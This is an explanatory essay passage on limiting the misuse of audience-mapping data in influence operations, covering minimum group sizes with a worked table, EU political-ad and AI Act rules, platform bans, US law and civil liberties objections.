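| Delay publication | Use of the map while an issue is live | Timely warnings |

Current tools are poor at predicting who will change their mind, so withholding susceptibility scores makes little difference to defenders or attackers. It matters more to withhold records of how opinions changed after particular messages, such as the persuasion transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute mostly keeps private.

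Vetting keeps out strangers but not trusted contractors such as SCL Group, which would probably have passed because it did audience research for British and American government bodies. Query logs can reveal that an approved user has started looking up a journalist's followers, but only if someone independent reads them. Data has to be deleted before copies spread, as copies of the data from Kogan's Facebook app did. Delaying release works best for short-lived subjects, such as a rumour about next week's vote. Distrust of a government changes slowly, so a map of that distrust could still help an attacker a year later.

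For audience maps, most of these measures are only proposals. But statistical offices have long used minimum group sizes, and vetting, logging and deletion are routine in data security. Experience in those fields shows how to apply the measures and where they fail, but not how much they would hinder an influence operation.

### An example with a minimum group size

Suppose a defender sorts 10,000 users by region, age and whether they believe that foreign troops are poisoning the water. The defender publishes the table but hides every group of fewer than 50 people. Each cell gives the number who believe the story, then the number who don't:

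| Region | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 140 / 1,260 | 180 / 1,320 | 220 / 880 |
| South | 90 / 910 | 130 / 970 | 170 / 730 |
| East | 60 / 740 | 110 / 790 | 150 / 550 |
| Islands | hidden / 138 | hidden / 169 | 95 / 155 |

Two of the 24 groups, with 12 and 31 people, disappear. Together they make up less than half a percent of all users but almost a third of the islands' believers, so a health ministry would know less about a place where the story has spread.

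The visible numbers add up to 9,957, so an attacker can work out that the hidden groups contain 43 people in total. If the defender also publishes the total for each age group in each region, the attacker can subtract 138 from the 150 young islanders and get exactly 12. To prevent this, the defender has to hide more groups or round the numbers. A tool that answers live queries has the same weakness, because a user can ask about two slightly different groups and compare the answers.

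The minimum group size also leaves the most useful result visible. On the islands, 38% of people aged 55 and over believe the story, compared with 19 to 21% of that age group elsewhere. An operation could use these figures to decide where to mobilise existing believers, and a ministry could use them to decide where to reassure them. A minimum group size doesn't hide the attitudes of large groups, and it doesn't always hide those of individuals. If all 60 people in a group believe the story, the table reveals what each of them believes.

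More detail makes the trade-off worse. If the defender divided each region into ten equal districts with the same mix of people, the largest group of believers would have 22 members. The table would then hide all 1,388 believers the defender wanted to find.

### EU law on political targeting

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) restricts what political advertisers can do with audience data. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and covers messages from political actors as well as messages designed to influence a vote or a law. Online, an advertiser or platform may use personal data to decide who sees such a message only under three conditions:

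1. Whoever controls the data collected it from the person concerned.
2. That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The method does not profile people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion or health.

A map of individuals' political beliefs, inferred from their public posts, would fail all three conditions. The published table in the example contains no personal data, so a campaign could use it to choose a local newspaper on the islands to advertise in. The campaign would need consent from islanders over 55 to target them with an advertisement on a social network. The conditions also apply when a platform automatically chooses who sees an advertisement.

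Advertisers who use such methods must disclose which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used and whether AI was involved. Official public information is exempt if it isn't designed to influence a vote or a law, so a ministry could usually correct a false rumour without following these rules.

The regulation has two important limits when applied to influence operations. It governs the use of data in advertising, while mapping an audience falls under general data protection law. It also exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. A paid operator with a fake account should not qualify for this exemption, but the account looks exempt until somebody discovers who runs it.

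The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, also covers commercial advertising. It bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, but it does not stop advertisers from targeting adults by age or region. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the act has so far failed to make it more transparent how well large platforms' measures prevent harm.

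### The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems altogether. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
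- The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One of the Commission's examples of a violation is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data to the point of causing significant harm. A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It could cover a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist violence.

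Most influence operations would probably escape these bans. The Commission interprets them narrowly, exempts lawful persuasion, and describes significant harm mainly as physical, psychological, financial or economic. A covert chatbot that changed people's views on tariffs might meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. An audience map on its own would not meet the second, because it doesn't influence anyone. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could interpret the bans more broadly.

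### How platforms responded

Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU instead of adapting to the new regulation. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) calls the requirements unworkable and objects to the restrictions on targeting. Meta's ban took effect on 6 October 2025. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), the journalist Ingo Dachwitz argues that the companies acted out of calculation.

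*The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) reports that in 2019 Google limited election ad targeting to age, gender and general location. But the EU regulation requires explicit consent even for targeting by age, so Google's earlier, less targeted product doesn't show that compliance would have been easy.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the bans hurt mainstream parties most. German political actors spent around €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election, and the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of spending on the major platforms. These figures show which parties lost a way to reach voters, but they don't measure how many votes the advertisements won. The group's complaint about transparency is better supported, because Meta's public library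 recorded who paid for a political advertisement and how they targeted it, while ordinary posts have no such record. The EU opened its own advertising database on 12 October 2026, but its use is still voluntary, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

The bans have also been easy to get around. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page that ran 121 political advertisements over 50 days during Hungary's 2026 election campaign to promote five AI-generated videos. Meta removed individual advertisements, but in 96% of cases the operators reposted the same content by the next day. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements researchers reported. In Ireland, politicians' advertisements were still appearing on Meta in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements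 continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026). An operation that keeps resubmitting its advertisements can therefore still use a platform to find an audience.

### Free speech and the American position

Limits on political targeting restrict speech, so European governments have to justify them under the European Convention on Human Rights. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes how the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political television advertising, partly because broadcasting has an "immediate and powerful effect". That argument would be harder to apply to microtargeting, because personalization made messages only slightly more persuasive in most experiments.

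The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's restrictions on political targeting, and one would be difficult to defend in court because the First Amendment protects political speech. Campaigns can buy consumer data and select voters by their likely views, as in the Wisconsin texting campaign. Narrower laws apply to foreign operations. Foreign nationals may not spend money to influence American elections, and a 2024 law bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A covert buyer could try to evade the 2024 law through a front company in another country.

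The federal government has also cut back its work against disinformation. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he called federal censorship, and that April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. This leaves more of the defensive work to companies, universities and nonprofits.

### The civil liberties objection

A government can use defensive tools to watch or silence its own citizens. The clearest evidence of this comes from China's market for public opinion monitoring and from OpenAI's reporting on its police-linked operations against dissidents.

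The tools are also better suited to surveillance than to persuasion, because they predict which side people are on much better than they predict who is persuadable. Knowing which side people are on is enough for a government to list its opponents, but a campaign that wants to change minds has to know who is persuadable.

Revilla and colleagues warn that governments could use a classifier like theirs for automated censorship and to suppress political opponents. Its test scores imply that it mislabelled about 34 of 655 messages of ordinary criticism as conspiracy theories, so a government that deleted everything it flagged would remove about one legitimate criticism in 20. The researchers propose showing which people and institutions in a message led to each decision, and leaving the final judgement to a human. They tested how far they could shorten these explanations without changing the classifier's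 answer, but not whether the explanations help moderators make fewer mistakes.

In the United States, the objection has focused on DARPA's INCAS programme. *Initiative #10*, by the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America, calls the programme a "censorship algorithm" and alleges that the army used it in a NATO campaign to suppress speech. The group names officials but gives no example of a post the software suppressed.

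DARPA's programme studied only foreign populations, and the agency required ethics approval even for research that used only aggregated public information. But these rules applied to the research, and DARPA expected the tools to be broadly useful to the military, intelligence agencies and other parts of the government. When a bidder asked whether responses such as protests and voting were of interest, DARPA answered that both online and offline responses were. This does not support the censorship allegation, but it shows why limits on a research programme cannot guarantee how later users of its tools will behave.

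Another reply is that a country without such tools would be defenceless against foreign campaigns. This is a good reason to detect fake accounts and track false stories, but a weaker reason to profile ordinary people, because group totals are often enough to decide whom to warn.

Vetting users doesn't help if a government is approved and then misuses the tool, and query logs help only if a court or an independent regulator can read them. Deleting individual profiles early and keeping only totals for large groups offers more protection, because an official who later wants a list of critics won't find names in the data.
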